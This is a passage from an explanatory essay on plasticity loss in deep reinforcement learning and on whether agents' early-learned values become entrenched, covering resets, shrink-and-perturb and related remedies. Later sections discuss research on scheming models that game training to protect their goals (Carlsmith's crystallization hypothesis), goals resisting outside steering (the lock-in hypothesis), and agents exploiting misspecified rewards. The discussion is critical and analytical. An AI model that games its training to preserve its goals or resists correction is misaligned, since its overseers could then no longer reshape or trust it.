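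The experiments on deep agents did not test how training length affects the revision of a learned value. Abbas and colleagues varied the length of each visit to a game, but then switched to a different game. Ahn and colleagues trained every task for the same 3 million steps. Nikishin and colleagues injected plasticity at different times without changing the reward. An experiment with the key could test this by training agents for, say, 1,000 and 10,000 rewarded trips, emptying the room, deleting the old trips from the buffer and leading every agent through the door the same number of times. A tabular agent with a fixed step size needs 52 empty trips in both cases. If a deep agent needed far more after 10,000 trips than after 1,000, and plasticity injection removed the difference, the network's rigidity would be the likely cause.

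## Does a rigid network imply fixed values?

Until someone runs an experiment like that on deep agents, the claim that they entrench early values rests on an inference:

1. Long training on changing targets makes a network slower to learn.
2. Agents store instrumental values in such networks.
3. Revaluing a means after its end stops paying requires the network to learn new targets.
4. So instrumental values that an agent learned early resist revaluation.

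The three premises are roughly true, but the conclusion is stronger than they allow.

There is good evidence that training slows learning, although the slowing doesn't build up steadily. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained Soft Actor-Critic on three simulated control tasks and added controlled amounts of noise to the agent's observations and actions. Plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training. Noise could speed up the loss in harder tasks but help the network stay plastic in easier ones. In the most difficult noisy settings, unstable temporal-difference learning did more damage than gradual loss of plasticity.

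Researchers also have trouble detecting loss of plasticity directly. *AltNet* (2025) uses an agent's performance as a proxy for its plasticity because the precise cause of the loss is still unknown. A poor score is weak evidence of a rigid critic, because stale data or an actor that keeps repeating old behavior can also lower it.

The premise that values are stored in the network fits agents that cache their values. An agent that plans computes values when it needs them, so when a reward changes, it only has to relearn that reward. An agent can also revise a value without changing its behavior, as Moskovitz and colleagues' simulated lever-presser did after long training.

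### Slower learning affects every value

A general loss of plasticity gives no reason to expect early-learned or instrumental values to be harder to revise than others. If a network learns at a tenth of its former speed, it takes ten times as long to revise any value, whether it learned that value last week or at the start of training.

Slower learning does favour values the agent has already learned. Suppose the agent values the key at 0.81 when the room is emptied, and a new errand worth 0.5 appears with an initial estimate of 0. In each round the agent visits the empty room once and runs the new errand once. With a step size of 0.1, the new errand's estimate overtakes the key's after 10 rounds. If rigidity cuts the effective step size to 0.01, it takes 96 rounds, because the old estimate falls more slowly and the new one rises more slowly.

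Early values could gain an extra advantage if most of the plasticity loss comes early, as Bordne and Biedenkapp found. By the time the agent met alternatives to its first tasks, its network would already learn more slowly. This is a reason to expect some entrenchment of early values, but it depends on when the loss happens and which values the agent had learned by then.

### A revaluation may be an easy change

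Revaluation may require much less of a network than fitting the scrambled targets of a probe task. The difference is large in the simplified network that Prakash and colleagues analysed.

Suppose the network already has a feature that is active whenever the agent is on the way to the room. Lowering the values along that route then moves the output in a direction to which the network responds strongly, with an eigenvalue of, say, 1. With a step size of 0.01, training removes nine tenths of the error in 230 steps. Along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01, the same reduction takes about 23,000 steps. A scrambled target puts much of its error in such weak directions, so a network could do badly on the probe and still revalue the key quickly.

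The opposite can also happen if the network represents the key and some useful object with the same features. A probe score averaged over many random targets doesn't show which distinctions the network has lost, so it is a poor guide to whether this particular value will change.

### Forgetting and recovery

Catastrophic forgetting is evidence against fixed values. The Rainbow agents that switched between Atari games lost their skill at each game between visits, even after Abbas and colleagues repaired their plasticity. But forgetting is a crude kind of revision, because it removes accurate values along with outdated ones and mostly happens when the old situations drop out of the training data.

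Slow revision also need not be permanent. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links loss of plasticity to the effective step size, which shrinks as the weights grow. In a layer with normalised output, for example, tripling all the weights leaves the output unchanged but makes the gradient a third as large. Plain gradient descent then moves the weights a third as far. Since the weights are also three times as large, their relative change is a ninth as large. Raising the step size ninefold would undo this. The paper reports that "re-warming" the effective step size in this way can recover many of the conditions in which networks learn new features early in training.

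An agent with the warm-start problem fits new data but generalises poorly from it. It might learn that keys are worthless in the mazes where it has seen the empty room, but keep fetching them in mazes it hasn't seen.

### Old goals in agents that learn quickly

The experiment closest to this question concerns what agents pursue, rather than their value estimates. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to find a coloured shape in small mazes. Each agent earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that did not reach it. Twelve agents each trained on one object for 3 million steps. Copies of them then trained on a second object for another 3 million steps, which gave 96 two-stage agents.

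Brown and Young then put every agent in new mazes that held two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. From these choices they gave each object a score, much like a chess rating, and averaged the scores to find how much the agent favoured each colour and shape. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The two-stage agents as a group showed the same persistence.

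These agents did not seem slow to learn, since their reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered rapidly. But when the new object shared a feature with the old one, they learned a much weaker preference for its other feature than agents without the earlier training did. Brown and Young describe both effects as "consistent with" loss of plasticity, but they didn't measure plasticity, and their mathematical model produces both effects without any loss of plasticity.

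In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises its value to a fixed target and then stops. The table shows a simplified version in which the target is 2, every feature starts at 0, and each change is split equally between colour and shape.

| Training | Blue | Diamond | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
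| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Blue and diamond keep their values in the second row because nothing in the second stage lowers them. In the third row, red is already worth 1 when training on the red cross begins, so the cross shape has to supply only part of the rest. The learner learns equally fast in all three rows. The model that Brown and Young fitted to their data also allows some features to matter more than others and training on one feature to change the value of another.

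The old value therefore seems to have persisted in these agents because the second stage gave them no evidence that blue diamonds no longer earned a reward. The model also covers mazes that contain an unrewarded object. In these mazes, training lowers the value of that object's features, but more slowly as the agent chooses the object less often. An old value might fall just far enough to stop affecting behaviour in training and then stay there.

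The order of training mattered less than its content. Across 298 agents, including some that trained with unrewarded objects present, the full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent preferred 87.7% of the time. A version without the order of the stages was right 87.1% of the time, and one using only the last stage was right 77.3% of the time. Order had strong effects mainly when the two goals shared a feature. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed and used a single algorithm and network design, so the result may not hold for other agents.

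### Shard theory and the path of training

Path dependence, the claim that a learner's final values depend on the order of its experiences, is central to shard theorists' account of values. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner treat human values as "shards", influences on decisions that past rewards formed and that particular situations activate. For example, when a friend's smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with that friend.

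Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, extends the idea to artificial agents. A reinforcement learner's actions affect what it observes next, so its present shards partly control which rewards it will meet and which shards those rewards will strengthen. In the maze, a shard for fetching keys takes the agent to doors, and rewards at doors strengthen the shard again. A shard for exploring side passages rarely gets the chance to lead to a reward. No part of this depends on a rigid network. (An agent that foresees how training would change it and resists on purpose, like Udell's example of a person who turns down a law school for fear of becoming more selfish, is a different matter.)

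Shard theorists hold that the schedule of rewards can shape an agent's final values, and they don't conclude that early values are impossible to influence. Udell hopes that researchers will learn to predict specific values from the schedule. Brown and Young's model somewhat supports this hope, because a version they fitted only to one-stage agents predicted the preferences of two-stage agents much better than chance.

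Critics accept that poor exploration can make an agent's values depend on its training path, but they doubt that this dependence survives broad training. They argue that an agent trained on many tasks will meet cases where fetching keys does not earn reward, and that training should favour agents that follow the reward. They also expect imitation of humans and better exploration methods to remove many bad early habits. Shard theorists can answer that training acts only on situations the agent reaches, and that the agent's existing shards influence which situations those are.

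Neither side has much direct evidence. Critics complained in 2022 that shard theorists had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network, and Udell considered the theory "probably not going to pan out". He also said it doesn't explain well how people sometimes recognise an old mistake long afterwards and learn from it without any new punishment, which looks more like a planner's revaluation than the slow retraining of a habit.

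*Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025) reports a search inside a small agent for a general goal-seeking capability that an experimenter could redirect. The search found no such capability, but it did find reflexes tied to particular goals, which the experimenter could partly redirect. If agents store instrumental values this way, seeing the empty room might correct only the reflexes that were active on that trip.

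### Desires that update too much or too little

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies AI designs modelled on the brain, describes a hypothetical agent with two learning processes. One learns facts about the world, and the other adjusts the agent's desires according to reward, much as temporal-difference learning adjusts values. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda teaches a person a fact without making them want anything new, whereas enjoying a new activity makes them want more of it.

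Byrnes expects the desire-learning process to fit the reward closely if it keeps running. His main worry is that it will fit too closely and the agent will exploit mistakes in how its designers defined the reward, so he considers pausing or limiting the updates as a possible safety measure. On his account, early desires normally stay fixed only when something stops the updates, which is close to the opposite of inferring fixed values from a rigid network.

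He does describe ways the updates can stop, including one he takes from a 2021 essay on "trapped priors" by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Some innate reactions, such as fear, can be set off by the brain's prediction of them. If the idea of a spider produces fear, the fear seems to confirm the prediction, even when the spider is harmless. A simple formula shows how this slows learning. Let V be the predicted fear, r the fear that the spider itself would justify, and w the share of the felt reaction that comes from the prediction:

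V ← V + α[(1 − w)r + wV − V] = V + α(1 − w)(r − V)

For a harmless spider, r is 0. With a step size α of 0.1 and w at 0, the fear halves in 7 encounters. With w at 0.99, halving takes 693 encounters. With w at 1, the fear never changes, even though α is still 0.1. Byrnes notes that such a reaction might survive thousands of repetitions and that changing it may take carefully designed exposure therapy.

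A trapped prior counts as an entrenched value if the weight on the prediction, w, grows with experience. If w is high from the start, the prior doesn't count, because a fresh learner with the same prediction would be just as slow to revise it. In both cases, revision is slow because the learning signal includes the learner's own prediction, as it does when critics recover slowly after priming.

Byrnes calls path dependence the "minor" peril of updating desires too little. Which desires get fixed may depend on the order in which the agent acquired them, its training environment or even the random seed, but he thinks people could still make some guesses about the outcome. He worries more that the concepts behind a fixed desire will shift. An agent with an unchanging desire for "human flourishing" could still behave differently as it learned more and its idea of flourishing changed.

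### Lock-in and crystallisation

Amaral and Aschheim (2025), in *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis*, compare language models to children, who imitate freely before they form a stable identity. They predict that AI systems approaching human-level generality will consolidate in a similar way, after which their goals, preferences and refusals will resist outside steering.

The hypothesis can be tested. If consolidation happens, reversing a settled preference should take more and more retraining and reduce some of the model's general ability. The preference should also survive further training on other tasks, with more than 80% of the change remaining. The hypothesis would be weakened if reversal took little retraining and did little harm to general ability, or if training on other tasks easily erased the preference.

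Amaral and Aschheim's own experiments tested something easier. They trained four small language models to adopt the persona of a cautious scientist, and at intervals measured how consistently each model refused requests under a set of prompts meant to sway it. Their measure is

RE = 1 − 2 × average of |p − p̄|

where p is the chance of refusal under one prompt and p̄ is the average over all the prompts. If the model refuses 90% of the time under half the prompts and 10% under the rest, RE is 0.2. If it refuses exactly half the time under every prompt, RE is 1. A high score therefore means that the prompts make little difference, which is not the same as having a firm preference.

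In a model with about 2 billion weights, RE rose from 47% to 64% within 20 training steps, then drifted back toward its starting level by step 75. In a 3-billion-weight model it rose from 17% to over 80%, but the peak coincided with a jump in disclaimers, which may explain part of the rise. The smallest model's refusals peaked, collapsed and partly recovered. These are fast changes in how steady a model is across prompts, and one of them mostly reversed. A comparison with entrenchment would require knowing how much training it takes to undo a consolidated preference, which the experiments did not measure. Amaral and Aschheim also cite work that found the default personas of aligned models fragile and easily overwritten.

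*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines a stricter idea, the "crystallization hypothesis", about a model that already has long-term goals and pursues reward in training only to protect them. According to the hypothesis, once such a model is aiming for reward, its goals already point it in the best direction for getting it, so training will improve its abilities and leave its goals alone.

Carlsmith doubts this because it assumes that goals and abilities occupy separate parts of the system. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for money to give away, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at it. Carlsmith expects the altruist to come to love good brickwork and feel revulsion at bad, and thinks his old values might not survive intact. If values and skills share circuitry, training one will change the other.

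He adds, crediting Katja Grace, that if many different goals would lead a model to pursue reward equally well, training would not favor the model's original goal over the others. A model whose goal was to make paperclips could then drift toward making staples.

Defenders of a looser version can reply that the old goals can change somewhat and still survive in a useful form. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible when training leaves some room for behaviour that isn't perfectly rewarded. He can imagine an animal-rights activist who works at a factory farm for decades, becomes less sensitive to the animals around him, and still donates his earnings to the cause.

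Carlsmith's argument is relevant to any value that shares weights with a skill, though he is not writing about plasticity. Crystallisation would also do little to preserve an instrumental value like the key's, because the argument relies on the goal continuing to produce high reward, and fetching the key no longer does so once the room is empty. An agent that still experiences the loss gets a training signal against the old value.

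### Does the path matter at all?

Some writers on AI alignment go further and argue that gradient descent tends to reach similar, highly capable solutions whatever path it takes. On their view, an agent's early goals are unlikely to survive long training, because a better-performing network may organise itself differently and store its goals elsewhere. They don't conclude that the final goals will be good, since capable agents with many different goals might earn the same reward in training.

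Some people argue that a network's early solution need not prevent a later one from forming. Their evidence comes from grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, learns the general rule. Studies of what happens inside these networks suggest that the general solution grows gradually from the start, alongside the memorised one, and eventually replaces it. Even people who make this argument say it's unclear how far the finding generalises.

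Experiments on loss of plasticity are the best evidence against the general claim that a network's training history doesn't affect where it ends up. Dohare and colleagues' networks ended up less accurate than fresh networks trained on the same images. Grokking experiments usually use a fixed set of examples and a fixed target, whereas a reinforcement learner has moving targets and collects its own data, so its early training has more ways to affect what comes later.

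If the path doesn't matter, the length of earlier training should not affect the key's final value, as long as the agent keeps opening the door to the empty room.

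## Remedies that erase: resets and shrink-and-perturb

Networks with a long training history often learn worse than fresh ones. Resets and shrink-and-perturb address this by making the old network more like a fresh one. In a reset, researchers replace some or all of the network's weights with new random ones during training. In shrink-and-perturb, they multiply every weight by a factor below one and add a little random noise. Both remedies change the weights but not the stored experience, so they can fix slow learning without changing what the agent then learns about the key.

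### What a reset replaces

Nikishin and colleagues introduced periodic resets in 2022 as a remedy for primacy bias. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train the agent normally until a reset is due.
2. Give the chosen layers new random weights, drawn in the same way as at the start of training.
3. Do the same for the target networks (the slow-moving copies that supply the critic's targets), and clear the optimiser's running averages for the replaced weights.
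4. Keep the replay buffer.
5. Return straight to normal training, with no extra updates to help the new weights catch up.

"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" applies periodic resets to three agents. SPR plays Atari games and also learns to predict its own future features. Soft Actor-Critic and DrQ control simulated robots.

| Agent | Weights reset | Interval in steps | Experience kept |
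|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Last of 5 layers | 20,000 | All |
| Soft Actor-Critic | All | 200,000 | All |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 layers | 200,000 | Latest 100,000 transitions |

The best number of layers to reset depends on the task. Resetting the whole SPR network noticeably lowered its scores, while DrQ did slightly better with three reset layers than with one. Nikishin and colleagues suggest that much of an Atari agent's knowledge lies in its features, which are harder to relearn than those for the robot tasks.

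The target networks matter because they could carry old values into the new critic. In the Soft Actor-Critic experiments described earlier, the target critic moved 0.5% of the way toward the critic at each update. If a researcher reset only the critic, the target critic would still be about half old after 140 updates, and the new critic would train on the target critic's estimates. When Nikishin and colleagues reset DrQ's networks one at a time, resetting the critic mattered most, but resetting the actor, critic and target critic together was most reliable.

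Clearing the optimiser's averages made almost no difference. Adam's old averages fade within about 1,000 updates anyway, which is short compared with the time between resets. DrQ did almost as well when each reset restored its original random weights as when it drew new ones, so bad luck in the initial weights doesn't explain why resets help.

Keeping the buffer was essential. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied DrQ's buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch. They describe the buffer as a kind of model of the world, because after a reset the agent has lost its behaviour but still has its record of what happened. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) compares training after a reset to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from an existing dataset.

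### Scores with and without resets

Nikishin and colleagues summarised their results with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. The Atari 100k benchmark limits the agent to about two hours of play in each of 26 games. A score of 0 matches random play and 1 matches a human. The robot tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the maximum score is 1,000.

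| Agent and benchmark | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Soft Actor-Critic, 10 control tasks | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, 19 control tasks | 569 | 762 |

These are gains of 26%, 31% and 34%. The 95% confidence intervals for Soft Actor-Critic overlap (549 to 753 with resets, 389 to 609 without), but those for SPR and DrQ don't. On Atari, resets raised SPR's score in Up N Down from 8,873 to 60,185 but lowered its score in Pong from 2.1 to −9.0.

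Each figure in the table comes from the best settings for that method, so the table doesn't show how much the benefit depends on the replay ratio. The scores below are for Soft Actor-Critic with its default one-step targets.

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

With one update per step, resets made the agent worse. Their advantage came from making high replay ratios usable. Nikishin and colleagues point out that resets add no computation. This is true at a fixed replay ratio, but the best agent with resets made nine times as many updates per step as the best agent without them.

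Resets did not improve performance on some tasks. In cheetah-run, where a simulated animal has to run, the ordinary agent already succeeded consistently even at 32 updates per step. Each reset caused a brief dip in performance, and the agent recovered within a few thousand steps. In hopper-hop and humanoid-run, it recovered and then exceeded its earlier level. Resets also fixed both DrQ failures described earlier, in which the critic learned nothing in the pole swing-up task and its estimates diverged in walker-stand. Because resets can repair both divergence and loss of plasticity, a better score after a reset doesn't show which problem the agent had.

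Bordne and Biedenkapp give some evidence on how long the repair lasts. They reset Soft Actor-Critic every 200,000 steps on three control tasks and measured the critic's plasticity throughout. On the two harder tasks with heavy observation noise, plasticity fell after each reset, but by less over time, and agents given only resets eventually kept nearly all of it from one reset to the next. This fits the swapped-buffer experiment, in which a fresh network did well when it started with a large and varied buffer. The advantage of resets over ordinary training grew with the observation noise, although resets didn't improve the final score on the third task, walker-run.

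Researchers disagree about whether gentler methods can replace resets. Nikishin and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights lowered Soft Actor-Critic's score from 501 to 412, and dropout lowered it to 219. But *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that weight decay, which also keeps weights small, did about as well on Atari as periodically resetting one layer. *SimBa* (2024) reports that Soft Actor-Critic with a new network design kept improving without resets as the replay ratio rose from 2 to 16. Adding resets improved it further, so the design did not fully replace them.

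### The drop after each reset

A reset agent acts badly until it has relearned its task. In a simulation this loses some reward, but on a real robot it could be dangerous. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents*, found that on humanoid-run the score fell to its starting level after every reset. In three other tasks, a robot had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and each hazard it entered added to its safety cost. Resets slightly improved the robot's reward but greatly raised this cost, because a reset discards correct values along with outdated ones, and the robot forgot which places to avoid.

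Kim and colleagues' alternative trains several agents on one shared buffer and resets them in turn. With two agents, one has always trained for at least half a cycle since its last reset. At each step, both agents propose an action, and the critic that has gone longest without a reset rates the proposals. The system then picks one at random, with a strong preference for the higher rating that a coefficient β controls. Suppose each action's weight is exp(β × its value ÷ the highest value), which fits the effect they report for β. If the recently reset agent's action rates 5% lower than the other, the system chooses it about 8% of the time when β is 50 and practically never when β is 300. On humanoid-run, a β of 300 nearly eliminated the performance drops after resets.

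The ensemble also did better than plain resets at low replay ratios. In the hazard tasks, it earned more reward with a much lower safety cost. It solved FourRooms, a grid world where the agent must find a goal among four rooms, while the ordinary agent and the agent with plain resets failed. Part of the gain comes from having two agents, but the ensemble did worse when Kim and colleagues removed the resets.

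This protection can delay adaptation when rewards change. If the room behind the door is now empty, a newly reset agent might propose walking past the key, but the oldest critic evaluates that proposal, and for a while it uses estimates learned before the change. After one full cycle, every critic has been reset, and any remaining influence of the old reward comes through the buffer.

*AltNet* goes further by never letting a newly reset network act. An active network controls the agent while a passive one trains on data from a replay buffer they share. At fixed intervals, the active network is reset and the two swap roles. With one update per step, they swap every 100,000 steps, so each network trains for that long before it acts.

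The *AltNet* researchers compared the methods on four control tasks with ten random seeds each, averaging the score over the whole of training.

| Method | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Actor-Critic without resets | 430 | 409 |
| Plain resets | 467 | 565 |
| Reset ensemble | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

Averaged over both replay ratios, AltNet scored about 38% above the agent without resets, 12% above plain resets and 6% above the ensemble. The margin over the ensemble is uncertain because a second table in the paper gives different scores for some tasks, which would make it about 11%. Plain resets again lowered the score in cheetah-run with one update per step, from 616 without resets to 530.

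AltNet did about as well when the researchers shrank both networks until together they were the size of one ordinary network, so its advantage doesn't come from having more weights. It did depend on keeping a long history, since cutting the replay buffer from 1,000,000 to 400,000 transitions lowered the scores. Stopping the resets after 400,000 steps, when the agent had already made most of its progress, also lowered them.

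The same researchers tested PPO on a simulated ant for 10 million steps. Plain resets made PPO's performance collapse because it has no stored experience to relearn from. AltNet reached nearly twice the performance of ordinary PPO and held it until the end of the run. Its passive network learned from the data the active network was collecting, so knowledge could pass between them without a replay buffer.

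### Shrinking the weights instead of replacing them

Shrink-and-perturb predates these resets. Ash and Adams (2020) designed it for the warm-start problem described earlier. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, they trained an 18-layer network on half of a set of small photographs and then on the whole set. It classified 74.4% of new images correctly, compared with 78.0% for a network trained on the whole set from scratch. On a harder set with 100 classes, the figures were 35.0% and 41.4%, and on photographs of house numbers there was almost no gap. Both networks fitted their training images equally well.

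Even a few passes through the first half of the data lowered the final accuracy. Ash and Adams also tried many combinations of batch size and learning rate, and some closed the gap. But those networks took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights, so they had in effect forgotten the first stage.

The remedy changes every weight before each new round of training:

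θ_new = λ × θ_old + noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. When λ is 1 and there is no noise, this is an ordinary warm start, and when λ is 0 the network starts again from small random weights. Ash and Adams took the noise from a freshly initialised network with its weights scaled down, so that each layer got noise of a suitable size.

In tests of shrink-and-perturb, a network received 1,000 more images each round. With the shrink factor λ at 0.6 and the noise scale at 0.01, it matched the accuracy of a network that started afresh each round and trained much faster. Training with some smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than starting afresh and was still faster.

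Both parts of the rule helped. In a separate test, noise without shrinking brought a warm-started network up to 54.4% accuracy, close to the 55.2% of a fresh one, but training took 165 minutes against 34. Shrinking only the last layer did no better than an ordinary warm start, whereas in SPR resetting the last layer worked best. But Ash and Adams wanted better accuracy on new images, while the SPR agent needed to use its stored experience better without losing its features.

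Ash and Adams attribute the effect to a difference in gradient size. A warm-started network has already fitted the old images, so they produce tiny gradients, while the new images produce large ones and mostly determine the weight updates. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident in all its predictions, which raises its loss on the old images and brings the two sets of gradients closer in size.

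Reinforcement learning researchers later adopted shrink-and-perturb to preserve plasticity. *DrM* (2023) uses it in agents that learn robot control from camera images. Using the network's original starting weights instead of new random noise lowered performance by only about 10% on one robot-arm task and made little difference on another. Like the DrQ test with repeated starting weights, this suggests that moving back toward an untrained state matters more than the particular random numbers.

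### The key's value after a reset

None of these reset experiments changed the reward, so the following figures for the key are calculated rather than measured. Suppose the agent collects experience for 1,000,000 steps while the room behind the door contains a reward of 1. Someone then empties the room, but the agent keeps opening the door as often as before. A full reset replaces every weight after another 200,000 steps. If the buffer keeps everything, five sixths of the stored visits predate the change, and averaging the returns from all stored visits gives the key a value of 0.81 × 5/6 = 0.675.

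Temporal-difference learning gives the same value. The average reward for opening the door is 0.833, which makes the corridor worth 0.75 and the key 0.675. The reset erases the old estimate of 0.81, but retraining restores five sixths of it. If another errand is worth 0.5, the agent still fetches the key.

More resets don't help much, because each new network learns from the same record. A network that fits the whole buffer behaves like the table in the first section that averages all its experience, and becomes slower to revise as the history grows. The table below shows the value a newly reset network would learn for the key with buffers of different lengths.

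| Steps since the room was emptied | Buffer keeps everything | Buffer keeps latest 1,000,000 steps | Buffer keeps latest 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.675 | 0.648 | 0 |
| 400,000 | 0.579 | 0.486 | 0 |
| 800,000 | 0.450 | 0.162 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.405 | 0 | 0 |

When the replay buffer keeps the full record, the key's value takes about 620,000 steps to fall below 0.5 and 9,000,000 to fall to a tenth of its original level. With DrQ's short buffer, the first reset 200,000 steps after the change would remove the old value completely.

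A short buffer would be an easy solution, but AltNet's scores fell when the researchers shortened its buffer. Correcting the stored experience is more precise. If the designers know that the room is now empty, they can set the reward of every stored opening to 0, or delete the old openings, and keep the rest of the experience. A reset network would then learn a value of 0 for the key without forgetting the other errands. This requires someone to know which stored rewards are wrong, which may be hard in a complicated environment.

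If a network trained on the corrected data still valued the key near 0.81, and a reset brought the value down to 0, the old weights would have been keeping the value high.

If the agent has stopped visiting the door, a reset network relearns the full 0.81 from the old openings. But a newly reset actor behaves almost at random for a while, so it may go through the door and find the room empty. Kim and colleagues found that resetting all the layers worked better than resetting the last two in grid worlds that needed a lot of exploration. So if an agent gives up the key after a reset, the cause may be the new experience rather than the recovered plasticity.

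An agent without a buffer has no old experience to relearn from. In the PPO version of AltNet, two swaps are enough to replace all the weights that existed when the room was emptied, and the new ones learn only from current trips. If those trips still include the door, the key's value should end up near 0. By contrast, in a 2021 method by Igl and co-workers, which Nikishin and colleagues describe, a new network learns by imitating the old one. The new network would inherit the habit of fetching the key even if the old network's experience were no longer available.

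### The key's value after shrinking

Shrink-and-perturb doesn't remove the old value even temporarily. Ash and Adams prove that if a ReLU network has no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) and no batch normalisation, multiplying all its weights by λ leaves its top-ranked answer unchanged. They prove this for classifiers, but the reasoning also applies to a network that estimates values, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. Each layer therefore multiplies the output by another λ, so a network with L layers gives outputs λᴸ times as large.

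In a three-layer network with λ at 0.8, every output is multiplied by 0.8³ = 0.512. The key's value falls from 0.81 to about 0.415, and the other errand's from 0.5 to 0.256. The agent still prefers the key, and the ratio between the two values is unchanged.

Shrinking does slightly shorten the revision of the key's estimate. If the estimate now learns only from empty trips, with an effective step size of 0.1, it takes 22 trips to fall to 0.081 without shrinking and 16 from the shrunken value of 0.415. But the agent's choice depends on how the key's estimate compares with the other errand's. With or without shrinking, the key's estimate has to lose the same proportion of its value to drop below the other, so the agent gives up the key after 5 empty trips in either case.

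Shrinking is much better at correcting errors of scale. If a critic's estimates have run away to 5,000, one shrink brings them to 2,560, and 13 shrinks bring them below 1, provided that the target networks shrink as well and training doesn't push the estimates back up. By the earlier calculation, ordinary training would take roughly 170,000 updates to do this. An outdated key may look like a runaway critic because its value is also too high, but shrinking doesn't correct it.

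Real networks usually have bias terms, and many use normalisation, so the scaling is only approximate. Ash and Adams found that shrinking hardly affected the accuracy of a small network with bias terms until λ fell below 0.6, and that a network with batch normalisation tolerated even stronger shrinking. A λ of 0.8 would therefore probably preserve the old ranking of actions.

Only the noise or later training can change the ranking. The noise is as likely to raise the key's value relative to the other errand as to lower it. Its purpose is to make the network better able to learn, and what the network learns next depends on the data. If five sixths of the stored visits still show a full room, training will raise the shrunken estimate from 0.415 to about 0.675.

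## Remedies that keep what was learned

Unlike resets, some remedies make it easier for the network to learn something different while keeping all or nearly all of its predictions. In the maze, the key's value would stay at or near 0.81 until new experience lowered it.

### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales the inputs to a layer's units. For each observation, it subtracts the layer's average input and divides by the standard deviation:

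a ← γ × (a − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

Here a is the input to one unit, and γ and β are numbers that the network learns, starting from 1 and 0.

Suppose four units receive the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the normalised inputs are about −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. These stay the same if growing weights multiply all four inputs by 100, or if training lowers every input by 10. Without normalisation, lowering the inputs by 10 would make them all negative, so ReLU units would output zero and stop learning from that observation.

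In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested layer normalisation, resetting the last layer, shrink-and-perturb, a penalty on large weights and other remedies on their image-naming task and two variants of it. Network designs that smooth the loss, such as layer normalisation, preserved plasticity best, in some cases better than resetting the last layer. Predicting a distribution over value ranges instead of a single number also preserved plasticity, but in several cases it made the learned policy less stable.

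Lyle and colleagues then added layer normalisation after every hidden layer of Double DQN and trained it on 57 Atari games, with three seeds per game. Scores improved across the benchmark without any retuning. In many of the games that gained most, the ordinary network's gradients for different inputs pointed in nearly the same direction, or the curvature of the loss was very uneven. But the researchers say they can't firmly attribute the improvement to better plasticity on this evidence.

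Researchers still don't know why layer normalisation works. Klein and colleagues suggest that it may keep the inputs to each unit in a useful range, pass gradients to dead units, or change the effective step size as the weights grow. Layer normalisation substantially improves learning on the simulated dog, where gradients otherwise explode, but harms it on the robot-arm tasks in Meta-World.

### Pulling weights toward their starting values

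The usual penalty on large weights pulls every weight toward zero. Klein and colleagues report that this often interferes with reinforcement learning, particularly in agents that learn values. A method called L2 Init pulls each weight toward its own starting value instead, by minimising

loss + λ × Σ (w − w₀)²

where w is a weight's current value, w₀ its starting value and λ the strength of the penalty. The idea is that a network's starting weights can fit new targets quickly, so staying near them should preserve that ability.

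Suppose a weight started at 0.05 and training moved it to 0.8. If the current task no longer needs the weight, the gradient of the loss with respect to it is zero, and the penalty moves it back toward 0.05. A penalty that closes 0.1% of the gap per step would halve the gap in 693 steps. If the task does need the weight, the gradient of the loss opposes the penalty and keeps the weight away from 0.05.

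Wasserstein regularisation, a variant of L2 Init, lets individual weights move further, as long as the weights as a group keep their original distribution. Suppose three weights start at 0.1, −0.2 and 0.5 and training changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and −0.2. The sum of squared changes in the L2 Init penalty is 0.74. The Wasserstein penalty sorts both sets before comparing them, so it is zero.

Klein and colleagues say that L2 Init improves plasticity, but that it is unclear whether it does so by keeping the weights small or in some other way. It also doesn't fully preserve what the network has learned. If the training data no longer included the key, nothing would stop the penalty from slowly returning the weights that encode its value to an untrained state. An agent could then lose the key's value without ever seeing the empty room. It could also lose accurate values for other errands it had stopped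 running.

### Recycling inactive units

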